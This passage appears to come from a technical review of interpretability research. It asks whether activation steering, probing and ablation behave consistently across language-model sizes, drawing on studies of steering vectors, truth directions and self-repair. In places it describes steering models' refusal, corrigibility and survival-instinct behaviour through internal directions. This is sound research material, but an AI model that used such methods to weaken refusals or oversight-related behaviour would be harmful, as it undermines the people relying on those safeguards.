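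The peak came at different strengths in different models, as in Llama 3, so Wu and colleagues chose the operating point separately for each model. They tried all 15 combinations of three depths (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of the way through the layers) and five strengths (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4). They split the concepts into four groups, found the combination with the largest average effect on three groups, and scored it on the fourth. They repeated this until each group had been scored once.

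Scoring on separate concepts matters because the best of 15 combinations ranks first partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new concepts. In the audit, for example, the single neurons that responded most selectively to a concept separated it from other material by about 6 standard deviations on the sentences used to pick them, but by only about 2 on new sentences.

The table compares the pass-rates at a fixed operating point (two thirds of the depth, c = 1) with those at the chosen ones.

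| Qwen3 model | Pass-rate, fixed point | Pass-rate, chosen point | Average effect, chosen point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | +9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | +17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | +6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | +13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | +13.1 |

Steering at the fixed point appeared to collapse in the larger models, even though the doses were equal fractions of the stream. At the chosen points, at least 17 of the 24 concepts passed in every model. The two columns of pass rates aren't strictly comparable, partly because the fixed-point figures seem to come from an earlier set of eight concepts, where each concept changes the rate by 0.125.

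Wu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the choice of layer. Every model did best at about 0.8 of its depth, so two thirds was too shallow for all of them. Since 0.8 was the deepest option tested, the best layer may be deeper still.

Refusal in Llama 2 was easiest to steer at 0.4 of the model's depth. The late peak in Qwen3 may come largely from scoring particular words. When *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* scored next words in four model families, steering worked where the residual stream already aligned with the model's output vocabulary, which happened only in about the last quarter of the layers. The best depth also varies by model family. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviors, including corrigibility and survival instinct, in four models. The best depths were between 0.35 and 0.52 in two Llama models and a Mistral model, but between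 0.63 and 0.70 in Qwen2.5.

Raj also recorded every dose as a fraction of the stream, but concluded that researchers still need to choose a layer and strength for each model. The chosen settings worked about as well on new questions, with an average gain of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 12.5 on the questions used to choose them. A study of values across sizes would need a similar protocol, but all four of Raj's models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

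### No detectable trend across five models

To test for a trend, Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the effect against the logarithm of model size. The slope was +0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The line therefore rises by 1.4 over the about 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B. By comparison, the effect itself rises by 7.8 from 0.6B to 1.7B and falls by 10.3 from 1.7B to 4B.

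The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no trend, but they are also compatible with a slope of +0.73. That slope would add 3.3 over the whole range, about a third of the effect in the smallest model. Wu and colleagues say only that they detected no trend, not that steerability stays constant. They estimate that ruling out a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. To show constancy, a study would have to choose in advance a slope too small to matter, then find that the whole interval lies between the negative and positive values of that slope.

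The published interval is probably too narrow for a question about size. It comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws concepts at random from the original 24 and refits the line. This measures how much the slope depends on the choice of concepts, but every draw uses the same five models, so it leaves out the uncertainty in generalizing from those five to other models. An ordinary regression on the five average effects in the table gives almost the same slope, +0.30 per doubling, with an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. Over 4.5 doublings, that interval runs from a fall of 17 to a rise of 19, while the average effect is 12. These results therefore can't rule out that steerability disappears with size or that it more than doubles.

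Each Qwen3 size is a separate training run, and the runs may differ in data and recipe, so even a clear slope across these models would not isolate the effect of adding parameters.

Which of two neighboring sizes shows the larger effect can also depend on the intervention. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) strengthened internal features connected with rhyme sounds in the two smallest Qwen3 models. The effect was larger in the 0.6B model than in the 1.7B for both rhymes tested (157-fold against 16.4-fold for one, 5.4-fold against 3.8-fold for the other). Concept steering, however, was nearly twice as strong in the 1.7B model as in the 0.6B. The rhyme features come from a separately trained tool, and differences in how well it was trained for each model may explain some of the gap.

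### Which correction removed the rise?

Wu and colleagues write that the apparent rise depended on the raw units, the readout and the operating point together, and that correcting any one of them removes it. Their main evidence is four versions of the experiment, which combine raw or relative doses with a fixed or chosen operating point. None showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62) with raw doses and a fixed point, and +0.31 (interval −2.87 to +4.05) with relative doses and chosen points. Wu and colleagues describe the other two versions as similarly flat.

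All four versions use the new score, which compares the target words with the control words. The trend stopped being significant once the score changed, even with raw doses and a fixed layer, so the comparison supports the claim about the readout. It doesn't test the other two corrections in the same way, because no version keeps the first-token probability and changes only the dose or only the operating point.

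Calibration also didn't flatten the slope within these four versions. The estimate is +0.31 after full calibration and +0.22 with raw doses and a fixed point, and the second interval only just includes zero. The steady rise in first-token probability is still poor evidence that steering emerges with scale, because it did not hold up under a better score, but the data are too noisy to rule out a modest real increase.

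The slope of +0.31 is the same as in the main analysis, but its interval is about eight times wider. Wu and colleagues attribute this to using three prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most. The wider interval is close to the one that comes from treating the five models as the sample, and it's the safer guide to how much can be concluded about model size.

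### Models from 24 to 72 billion parameters

Steering also worked for the five largest models in the audit. The table gives the average effects by family, with 95% intervals for the large models.

| Family | Up to 14B (fine grid) | 24B and above (coarse grid) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3-8B +13.2, Qwen3-14B +13.1 | Qwen3-32B +4.9 (2.7 to 7.2), Qwen2.5-72B +7.1 (6.0 to 8.3) |
| Llama | 1B +11.0, 3B +13.1, 8B +11.0 | 70B +4.5 (3.0 to 6.1) |
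| Mistral | 8B +7.0 | 24B +5.5 (4.5 to 6.4) |
| Gemma | 9B +21.0 | 27B +22.9 (18.5 to 27.1) |
| Phi | 3.8B +29.4, 14B +17.8 | none |

All five intervals for the large models lie well above zero, so steering still has an effect at scale. The Qwen and Llama rows don't establish a decline, even alongside the result in Llama 2, because Wu and colleagues tried only six combinations of layer and strength on the large models (depths of 0.67 and 0.8, and strengths c of 0.5, 1 and 2). If a model's effect were 13 at c = 0.25 and 5 at c = 0.5, the finer grid used for the smaller models would give 13 and the coarse grid would give 5. Rescoring the smaller models on the six coarse combinations would show how much of the drop comes from the grid.

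The large models also ran with compressed weights. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 made little difference in Qwen3-32B, where the effect was +4.9 at one precision and +4.3 at the other. This comparison doesn't cover the 4-bit versions of the largest models.

Differences between model families are at least as large as any difference between sizes. Among the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the effect ranges from +7.0 in Mistral's model to +21.0 in Gemma. A comparison that mixed families could therefore show the effect rising or falling with size, depending on which family the large model came from.

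### Equal doses with unequal effects

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal relative doses may not affect the model's computation equally. One reason is that a few coordinates of the stream can grow very large while barely changing what the next layer computes, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* points out. For example, a stream of (100, 3, 4), whose first coordinate is one of these, has a length of about 100. A dose of 0.1 is then a push of 10, which is twice the length of the remaining part, (3, 4). In a model without the large coordinate, the same dose is a push of 0.5.

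The later layers may also be more sensitive to some directions than to others, so Luo and colleagues match their pushes by how much they disturb the output on unrelated text. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered two models to perform simple language tasks and found that Llama responded selectively to the direction for its task, whereas Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same length.

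The steering vectors that worked in their experiment were much longer than the natural change in the model's state between a prompt with scrambled examples and one that demonstrated the task properly. They were 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors of the natural length had very little effect. Steering with a large vector can therefore succeed without recreating the state the model is normally in when it does the task.

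In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the steering strengths that score best may be too strong for ordinary use. In their example from Llama-3.1-8B, a Paris direction at c = 0.2 turned a story about a woman with her morning coffee toward a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower, and the prose stayed fluent. At c = 0.35, the model just repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The two lowest strengths in the scoring grid are 0.25 and 0.5, so for that concept most of the grid is too strong for the model to write coherently. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar limit in a 7B Qwen model. Stronger steering brought out more of the target concept, but a combined score that included fluency and instruction following peaked at moderate strengths.

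Raj deals with this by choosing the steering that has the strongest effect without lowering scores on three general exams by more than a set amount. With a limit of one percentage point, not steering at all was the best choice in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction. Comparing model sizes under such a limit could give a different result from comparing only their largest effects.

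### From Paris to justice

The audit's most consistent result is that a linear probe could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the residual stream in all 17 models, accounting for 43% to 68% of the variation in most cases. This test involves no steering, so a badly chosen dose can't distort it. Showing that a representation stays readable as models grow is much easier than showing that adding it keeps the same effect.

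Abstract concepts were the hardest to steer. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was +20.4 for objects, +17.4 for people, +14.6 for cities, +8.2 for animals and +7.5 for abstractions such as freedom and justice. The scoring method may partly explain this, because freedom and justice often appear in the same sentences. A push toward one could therefore also raise the words for the other, and the score subtracts that increase. Abstractions are the closest thing in the experiment to values, but the 12 pairs are spread over five categories, which leaves too few abstract pairs to test separately for a trend.

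The Paris direction comes partly from sentences that contain the words the score counts, and it works best near the output, so it may do little more than make those words more likely. Wu and colleagues suggest building the directions from sentences that leave out the name, and scoring something other than words. This matters for values because a direction that makes a model more likely to write "justice" may not make its decisions fairer.

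## How consistently steering works across inputs and models

The Llama and Qwen3 results are averages over many questions or prompts, and different patterns can produce the same average. For example, one honesty vector might raise the score of the honest answer by 1 on each of ten questions, while another could raise it by 3 on six of them and lower it by 2 on the other four. Both have an average effect of 1, since (6×3 − 4×2)/10 = 1, but the second vector makes the model less honest on 40% of the questions.

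Effect size is the average shift across inputs, and reliability is how consistently individual inputs move in the intended direction. One can change without the other as models grow. If a larger model responded half as strongly to every question, the uneven vector's average effect would fall to 0.5, but the vector would still move four questions in ten the wrong way.

### Scoring one input at a time

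Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this variation between inputs in detail. They use questions with two possible answers and score each one by a logit difference:

m = logit(trait answer) − logit(opposite answer).

If the model considers only those two answers, m is the log-odds of the trait answer. The model picks the trait answer half the time at m = 0 and 73% of the time at m = 1. Tan and colleagues compute m at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and fit a straight line whose slope is the steerability. If m is −1, 1 and 3 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means that adding the vector pushes the model toward the opposite answer, and they call such an input anti-steerable.

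Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, use a simpler test at a single steering strength. They measure the share of inputs for which steering lowers m, which is the wrong direction. A vector unrelated to the trait should raise m for about half of the inputs and lower it for the rest, so a share of 50% means that the steering is no better than using an unrelated vector.

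A badly calibrated dose distorts the wrong-way share less than the average effect, which makes the share useful for comparing models of different sizes. As long as the response is linear, doubling the dose doubles every shift but reverses none of them. This reasoning doesn't cover very strong steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. Multiplying the vector by eight moved almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. Although the paper calls these prompts "anti-steerable", they barely respond rather than move the wrong way, so its figure isn't comparable with the shares that Braun and colleagues report.

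### Forty datasets, two models

Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets. Most come from a large collection of questions that a language model wrote about personas and behaviors relevant to AI risk. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21.

In every dataset, steerability varied widely across inputs, and some inputs had negative slopes, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, this happened for nearly half of the inputs. Most inputs clustered around a high positive slope for corrigibility toward neutral changes of goal, while the inputs for the preference for immediate reward split into two clusters.

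Part of the variation came from the layout of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether A or B was the trait answer, so the vector shouldn't have favored either letter. Even so, the corrigibility vector worked better when the trait answer was B, and a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. Suppose steering raises the trait answer's score by 1 relative to the other answer, and also raises B's score by 2 relative to A's. The trait answer then gains 3 when it is B and loses 1 when it is A. The average effect is +1, but half of the inputs move the wrong way. Steering could therefore look more reliable in a larger model with a weaker letter bias, even if the trait direction has the same effect. Letter and yes/no biases explained a large part of the variation in some datasets, but in many others most of it remained unexplained.

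Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77, where 1 means the datasets ranked in the same order and about 0 means the orders were unrelated. It fell to 0.59 when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model.

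The rank correlation compares only the order of the slopes, so it is compatible with any overall rise or fall in steering strength with model size. If every slope in the 14B model were half the corresponding slope in the 7B model, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though steering was half as strong. The finding suggests that a behavior that is easy to steer in one model will probably be among the easier ones in another. It also concerns average slopes for whole datasets, not the share of inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction.

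Steerability under the original prompts predicted steerability under the altered prompts better in Llama (a rank correlation of 0.89) than in Qwen (0.69). Qwen, the larger model, was less consistent, but it also came from a different company and had different training data and a different architecture. Tan and colleagues list testing only two models as a limitation and recommend tests on larger ones.

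### Why some behaviors steer more reliably

Braun and colleagues returned to the 7B Llama model to look for the cause, using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. They built each vector in seven ways, varying whether the training prompts included an answer letter, an instruction or five worked examples, and tested it on 500 questions. All seven methods moved the answers in the intended direction on average, but 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on the method. Across datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%, so the most steerable behaviors responded as intended almost every time, while the least steerable did no better than with an unrelated vector.

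Steering vectors for the same behavior often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well. The directions differed partly because some recipes record the residual stream at the answer letter and others at the token before it, where the model is computing something different. Since vectors with different directions can steer about equally well even within one model, similar steering results in a small and a large model are weak evidence that the two share a representation.

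The best predictor of success was how closely the differences from the training pairs agreed in direction. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer inputs that steering pushed the wrong way. In the earlier example, the differences (4, −1) and (2, 1) averaged to (3, 0), and their cosine similarities to that average are 0.97 and 0.89. The differences (1, 5) and (5, −5) also average to (3, 0), but their similarities to it are only 0.20 and 0.71. Both sets give the same steering vector, but only the first suggests that the behavior has one consistent direction.

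A related predictor is how cleanly the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun and colleagues project the activations onto the line between the two averages and compute

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the trait answers and the opposite answers on that line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their spreads. If the averages are 2 apart and both spreads are 1, d′ is 2 and the groups overlap little. If both spreads are 4, d′ is 0.5 and they overlap heavily. Steering was more reliable where d′ was high. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer treatment of the same 7B model, argues that steering fails where a straight line is too simple to approximate how the model represents the behavior.

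*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), however, reports that measures of separation did not predict steering success across 50 behaviors, including personality traits and forms of misalignment. The two studies may disagree because one defines success by how strongly the output expresses the trait and the other by the scores of two fixed answers.

If agreement does predict reliability, researchers could look for an effect of model size with less work, by measuring agreement in models from 1B to 70B parameters without steering any of them. They would still need to check the result by steering, because a measure that correctly ranks behaviors within one model may be wrong when comparing models on the same behavior.

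### Thirty-six models and three other methods

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of steering, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It didn't test value vectors.

One of the methods, DoLa, compares the next-word probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier layer, instead of adding a vector. It favors the words that have gained the most, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in later layers. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on small and large versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. On a test of factual news completions, it changed accuracy by only about one percentage point in either direction, both at 7 or 8 billion parameters and at 70 or 72 billion, so there is no trend with size to explain.

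The other two methods are meant to make a model perform a simple task, such as naming a country's capital or giving the opposite of a word, without showing it examples. One method adds a function vector to the stream. This vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module. The other method replaces the stream at one layer with a task vector, which is a copy of the stream recorded after the model has read five examples. Da Silva and colleagues scored both methods by dividing the model's accuracy with the vector and no examples by its accuracy with five examples.

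Task vectors reached at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in 35% of model-task combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with standard settings, and in 52% after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads. Even the 52% is a favorable estimate, because it comes from the best of a very large number of settings for each model.

Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors were more stable in larger models and worked decently in all seven with 13 billion parameters or more. But for technical reasons they did not test task vectors on Gemma 2, whose 27B version did especially badly with function vectors, so those seven leave out the most likely exception. For function vectors, they found almost no pattern across models. None of the design features they compared, including number of layers, number of heads and vocabulary size, explained the failures.

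Models of nearly the same size can organize the same task differently. For naming capitals, a vector built from 2 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, a 6B model, came close to the best result. In a 7B Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Further training into an assistant improved function vectors on average but tended to weaken task vectors. A comparison of sizes that mixes base models with assistants could therefore show a trend caused by this training rather than by size.

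### Concepts that line up with the output vocabulary

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa proposes an explanation for why steering works for some concepts and not others, and applies it to Pythia models of five sizes. A model's output matrix normally turns the final layer's residual stream into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Billa applies that matrix to the residual stream at each layer and measures the share of prompts for which the correct next word already has the top score. This share is the concept's linear accessibility at that layer.

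The reasoning behind it is short. Write C for the step that turns a stream into word scores. This step is roughly linear, so adding a vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Steering toward "Paris" should therefore work if C(d) gives "Paris" a high score. A concept has high accessibility when its directions already line up with its words. In a 2B Gemma model, Billa steered prompts about London toward Paris. At layer 22, where accessibility was 0.20, the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, where accessibility was zero, its completions didn't change.

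Across about two dozen concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia and metal or wood, accessibility predicted the steering effect with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The order of the concepts was also similar across models. Accessibility in a 1.5B Qwen model predicted steering in an 8B Llama model with a correlation of 0.85. This fits Tan and colleagues' conclusion that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

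The Pythia results cover 23 of these concepts. Accessibility is the value at each concept's best layer, averaged over concepts.

| Pythia model | Average accessibility | Concepts with accessibility above 0.1 | Average rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 9 | 0.037 |

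The third column counts the concepts that pass a threshold of accessibility, and their number grows from 5 to 9 and then levels off. Billa describes these concepts as steerable, but the count is a prediction of steering, not a measured result. The prediction can be wrong. In the 2B Gemma model, the concept of odd and even numbers had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering raised the target word's probability by less than one percentage point, because the vector favored more than 13,000 other tokens over that word.

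The measured effect, in the last column, more than triples from 160M to 410M, drops at 1B, and then climbs back to its 410M level. Steering therefore works as well on the 410M model as on one 17 times its size, and the overall increase depends entirely on including the 160M model.

Accessibility rises at every step, but it counts only prompts where the correct word ranks first. A larger model that gets more answers right will score higher for that reason alone. In the Gemma model, accessibility was between 0 and 0.17 on prompts the model got wrong and between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts it got right.

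The vectors were also not scaled to a common length. In the Gemma model, the vector for metal or wood had a length of 133, and the one for natural or artificial had a length of 2.4. Steering toward "natural" or "artificial" had no effect, but the steering was also about 55 times weaker. The short vector may mean that the model barely distinguishes the two classes, in which case weak steering isn't the only reason for the failure. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would test whether steering still fails at the same strength.

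It's doubtful how far the account extends to values. The Pythia tests all concern one correct next word, but a model can refuse or be honest in many different words. When steering refusal in a 1B Llama model, Billa had to measure instead how well the direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. That measure closely tracked the steering effect from layer to layer, and steering already worked in the middle of the model, as it did in Llama 2. Among the two-way concepts, "dangerous or safe" is the closest to a value, and its accessibility in the Gemma model was zero.

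### Reliability at several sizes of one family

Two studies from 2026 come close to measuring how the reliability of steering changes with model size. One of them, *Look Before You Steer*, steered refusal in Gemma 2 with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits the residual stream into thousands of candidate features. In the 2B model, 12 of 100 refusal-related features failed to change behavior enough at any tested strength, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9B model.

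This apparent gain in reliability may reflect a difference in depth, because both figures come from layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and about halfway through the larger one. In the 2B model, moving two layers later raised the failures from 12% to 27%. The failing features did reduce refusals at higher strengths, so the count also depends on the highest strength tested. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues don't compare pass rates between their coarse and fine grids. The figures are also shares of features rather than inputs, so a feature could pass easily and still push a third of requests the wrong way.

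*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy averaged over 11 tasks for three Llama models. Ordinary linear steering reached 51.3% in the 1B model, 73.8% in the 8B and 74.4% in the 70B. A version that adapts the steering to the context reached 56.5%, 82.7% and 88.3%, so its lead grew from 5 points to 14. Inputs to a larger model may vary more in how much steering they need, which would make a fixed vector less reliable. However, accuracy also depends on how well each model does the tasks without steering, and the 1B model belongs to a different Llama release from the other two.

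No study has reported the share of inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect for several model sizes in one family, so there is no evidence that reliability rises or falls with size. The experiment wouldn't be difficult. If steering backfires on about a third of inputs, testing 500 questions per model gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points for one model and 6 for the difference between two. With 50 questions per behavior, as in the Llama 2 tests by Panickssery and colleagues, the margin for the difference is about 18 points, which would hide most plausible changes.

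Steering may have had less effect on refusal scores in the larger Llama 2 models because it moved the score less on every question, or because it moved the score the wrong way on more questions. Stronger steering would make up for a uniform weakening, but it would increase the error on questions where steering already moves the score the wrong way.

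## Removing and swapping representations in models of different sizes

Steering doesn't show what a model normally relies on, so researchers also remove representations or swap them between prompts. The best-studied representation close to a value is of whether a factual statement is true. This differs from honesty because a model can represent a statement as false and still assert it.

### Locating truth in Llama 2

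By 2023, several groups had trained probes to detect truth, but critics had shown that some failed on changes as simple as adding "not" to a statement. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) returned to simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and studied the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find where the models represent whether a statement is true. The prompt gives two example statements labeled "TRUE" and "FALSE", then states that Chicago is in Canada and leaves the label blank. Replacing Chicago with Toronto makes the statement true. They copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much more likely "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE".

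Copying the residual stream had a strong effect at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the stream already points to the answer word. It also had an effect at the last word of the statement and the period after it. Neither the city nor the answer appears there, which suggests that these positions hold the truth of the statement as a whole. The 7B and 13B models stored this information at the period for statements about both cities and Spanish words, but the 70B model did so only for cities. The best token to intervene on may therefore change with model size.

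The direction also changed with model size. In the 7B model, statements that one number is larger or smaller than another clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, they separated along the same direction for both comparisons. Marks and Tegmark took this as evidence that larger models develop a more general representation of truth. Even a toy transformer with a single layer can develop a linear truth representation, though, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Its training text grouped true statements with true ones and false with false, and the model memorized individual facts before it learned to separate true from false.

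### Equal accuracy with unequal effects

To test whether the direction affects answers, Marks and Tegmark added it to the stream on false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it on true ones. For false statements, the score has the same form as the one for activation patching:

normalized indirect effect = (pushed − false) / (true − false).

The score is the increase the push causes in the average P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for false statements, divided by the difference in that average between true and false statements without the push. At a score of 1, the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. Dividing by each model's own gap between true and false makes the score better suited to comparing models of different sizes than a raw change in probability. The paper reports the score for the 13B and 70B models but not for the 7B.

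The table averages their results over four sets of true and false statements used to build the direction. Logistic regression is a standard way to train a linear probe. The last row uses a direction built by contrasting likely and unlikely final words in text that isn't factual.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
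| Truth, difference in means | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Truth, logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Likely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

How the truth direction's influence changes with model size depends on the method and data used to find the direction. With logistic regression, its average influence more than triples, from 0.24 at 13B to 0.79 at 70B. With difference in means, it rises only from 0.72 to 0.83, and it falls from 0.84 to 0.74 if the direction comes from statements about cities alone.

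High probe accuracy did not guarantee a large causal effect. Logistic regression probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy in both models. Pushing activations along the probe directions had effects of only 0.07 and 0.13 in the 13B model, but 0.54 and 1.02 in the 70B. Even difference in means did poorly with this training set in the 13B model (0.26 and 0.53), probably because the opposite directions for the two comparisons partly canceled in the average.

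Logistic regression finds the direction that separates true from false with the fewest errors, so it tilts away from other features that overlap with truth. The push along this direction is also smaller, because Marks and Tegmark scale each push to raise the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. In the earlier example, the groups differ by (2, 1) and the direction (0.5, 1) separates them best. The push along the difference is (2, 1), and the push along the separating direction is (0.8, 1.6). Both raise that probe's score by 2, but the second moves the first coordinate less than half as far and is shorter overall (1.8 against 2.2). Under this scaling, a tilted direction always gets a shorter push than the difference does, so the weakness of logistic regression may be partly due to the smaller push. The total push may also differ between the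 two models, since it is added at every layer where patching had located the truth of the statement.

The last row of the table shows that, in the 13B model, the direction for likely text made the model label false statements "TRUE" about as effectively as the truth directions did, so the effect may not be specific to truth. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so a model that assigns a statement a higher probability will also tend to label it true. The 70B results are better evidence that the truth directions represent truth itself, but only when the intervention pushes the model from true to false. Negated statements would be a stricter test because the true ones tend to be less probable than the false ones.

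Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, later tested true/false judgments in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, then replaced individual neurons' values with those from the partner statement. One neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They intervened at the token where the model gives its answer, so these neurons may belong to a later stage of processing than the direction that Marks and Tegmark found. The four models are also too close in size to show a trend with size.

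### How self-repair hides what a component does

Suppose an attention head adds 10 units to the score of the right answer. Removing it may not lower the score by exactly 10, because later parts of the model use the head's output and their contributions change as well.

| Part of the model | Contribution before removal | Contribution after removal |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 10 | 0 |
| A backup head | 2 | 5 |
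| A suppressing head | −6 | −2 |
| Everything else | 4 | 4 |
| Total score | 10 | 7 |

The backup head adds 3 more than before and the suppressing head takes away 4 less, so they restore 7 of the 10 units and the score falls by only 3. The ablated head's direct effect is 10, but ablation measures only its total effect, which is 3. If the same head contributed 10 units in a larger model whose later layers restored only 4, ablation would lower the score by 6. The head would then appear twice as important in the larger model, although its own contribution was the same.

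In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recorded how every later layer responded. They used a 7B model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge. A later attention layer often added more to the score of the model's favored word, and late MLPs that normally lower that score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where the response was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused this kind of compensation.

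Some of the repair happens without backup components. Just before the output, the model divides the residual stream by its overall scale. If removing a head shrinks that scale from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution counts 1.25 times as much. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the scale shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined when they replaced a head's output with one from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

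Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, at least for true/false verdicts. On their account, nothing switches on when a component disappears, because the parts that seem to repair the damage were already working against that component. They vary the component's signal gradually, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for the midpoint between the true and false statements, and −1 for the partner's value. The contribution of a later neuron then follows

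E = own + γλ.

With own = 1 and γ = −3, for example, the neuron contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at the midpoint and +4 after a full swap. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The final rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. Intermediate doses left out of the fit fell close to the straight line, whereas a switch would produce a flat line and then a rise.

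Their argument also affects how to interpret an ablation. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero removes the difference between the two statements, but it also moves the neuron past its false value, to λ = −2 on a scale where the true value is 1 and the false value is −1. If the neuron's values were 2 and −2, zero would be the midpoint, and the same ablation would only remove the difference. A larger model could therefore lose more behavior to zeroing simply because its components normally have values further from zero.

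### Repair in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether self-repair changes with model size. It uses Pythia models, which were trained on the same text in the same order, so they differ in little besides size. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that hasn't been repeated. A small set of attention heads retrieves the name, and a few others partly suppress it.

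Removing ten retrieval heads does more damage in some models than in others, so Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablation until the direct damage was about 0.8 logits in every model. They then measured how much the right name's score actually fell relative to the wrong name's.

| Pythia model | Direct damage | Fall in the score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
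| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models made up for slightly more than all of the damage, while the three largest made up for less than half of it. Most of the change comes in the single step from 1.4B to 2.8B parameters, so it looks more like two kinds of response than a gradual decline.

One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final score, compared with 0.2 logits in the 12B model. The group suspects that small models overshoot the right answer in their middle layers and correct later, whereas large models reach the answer more directly.

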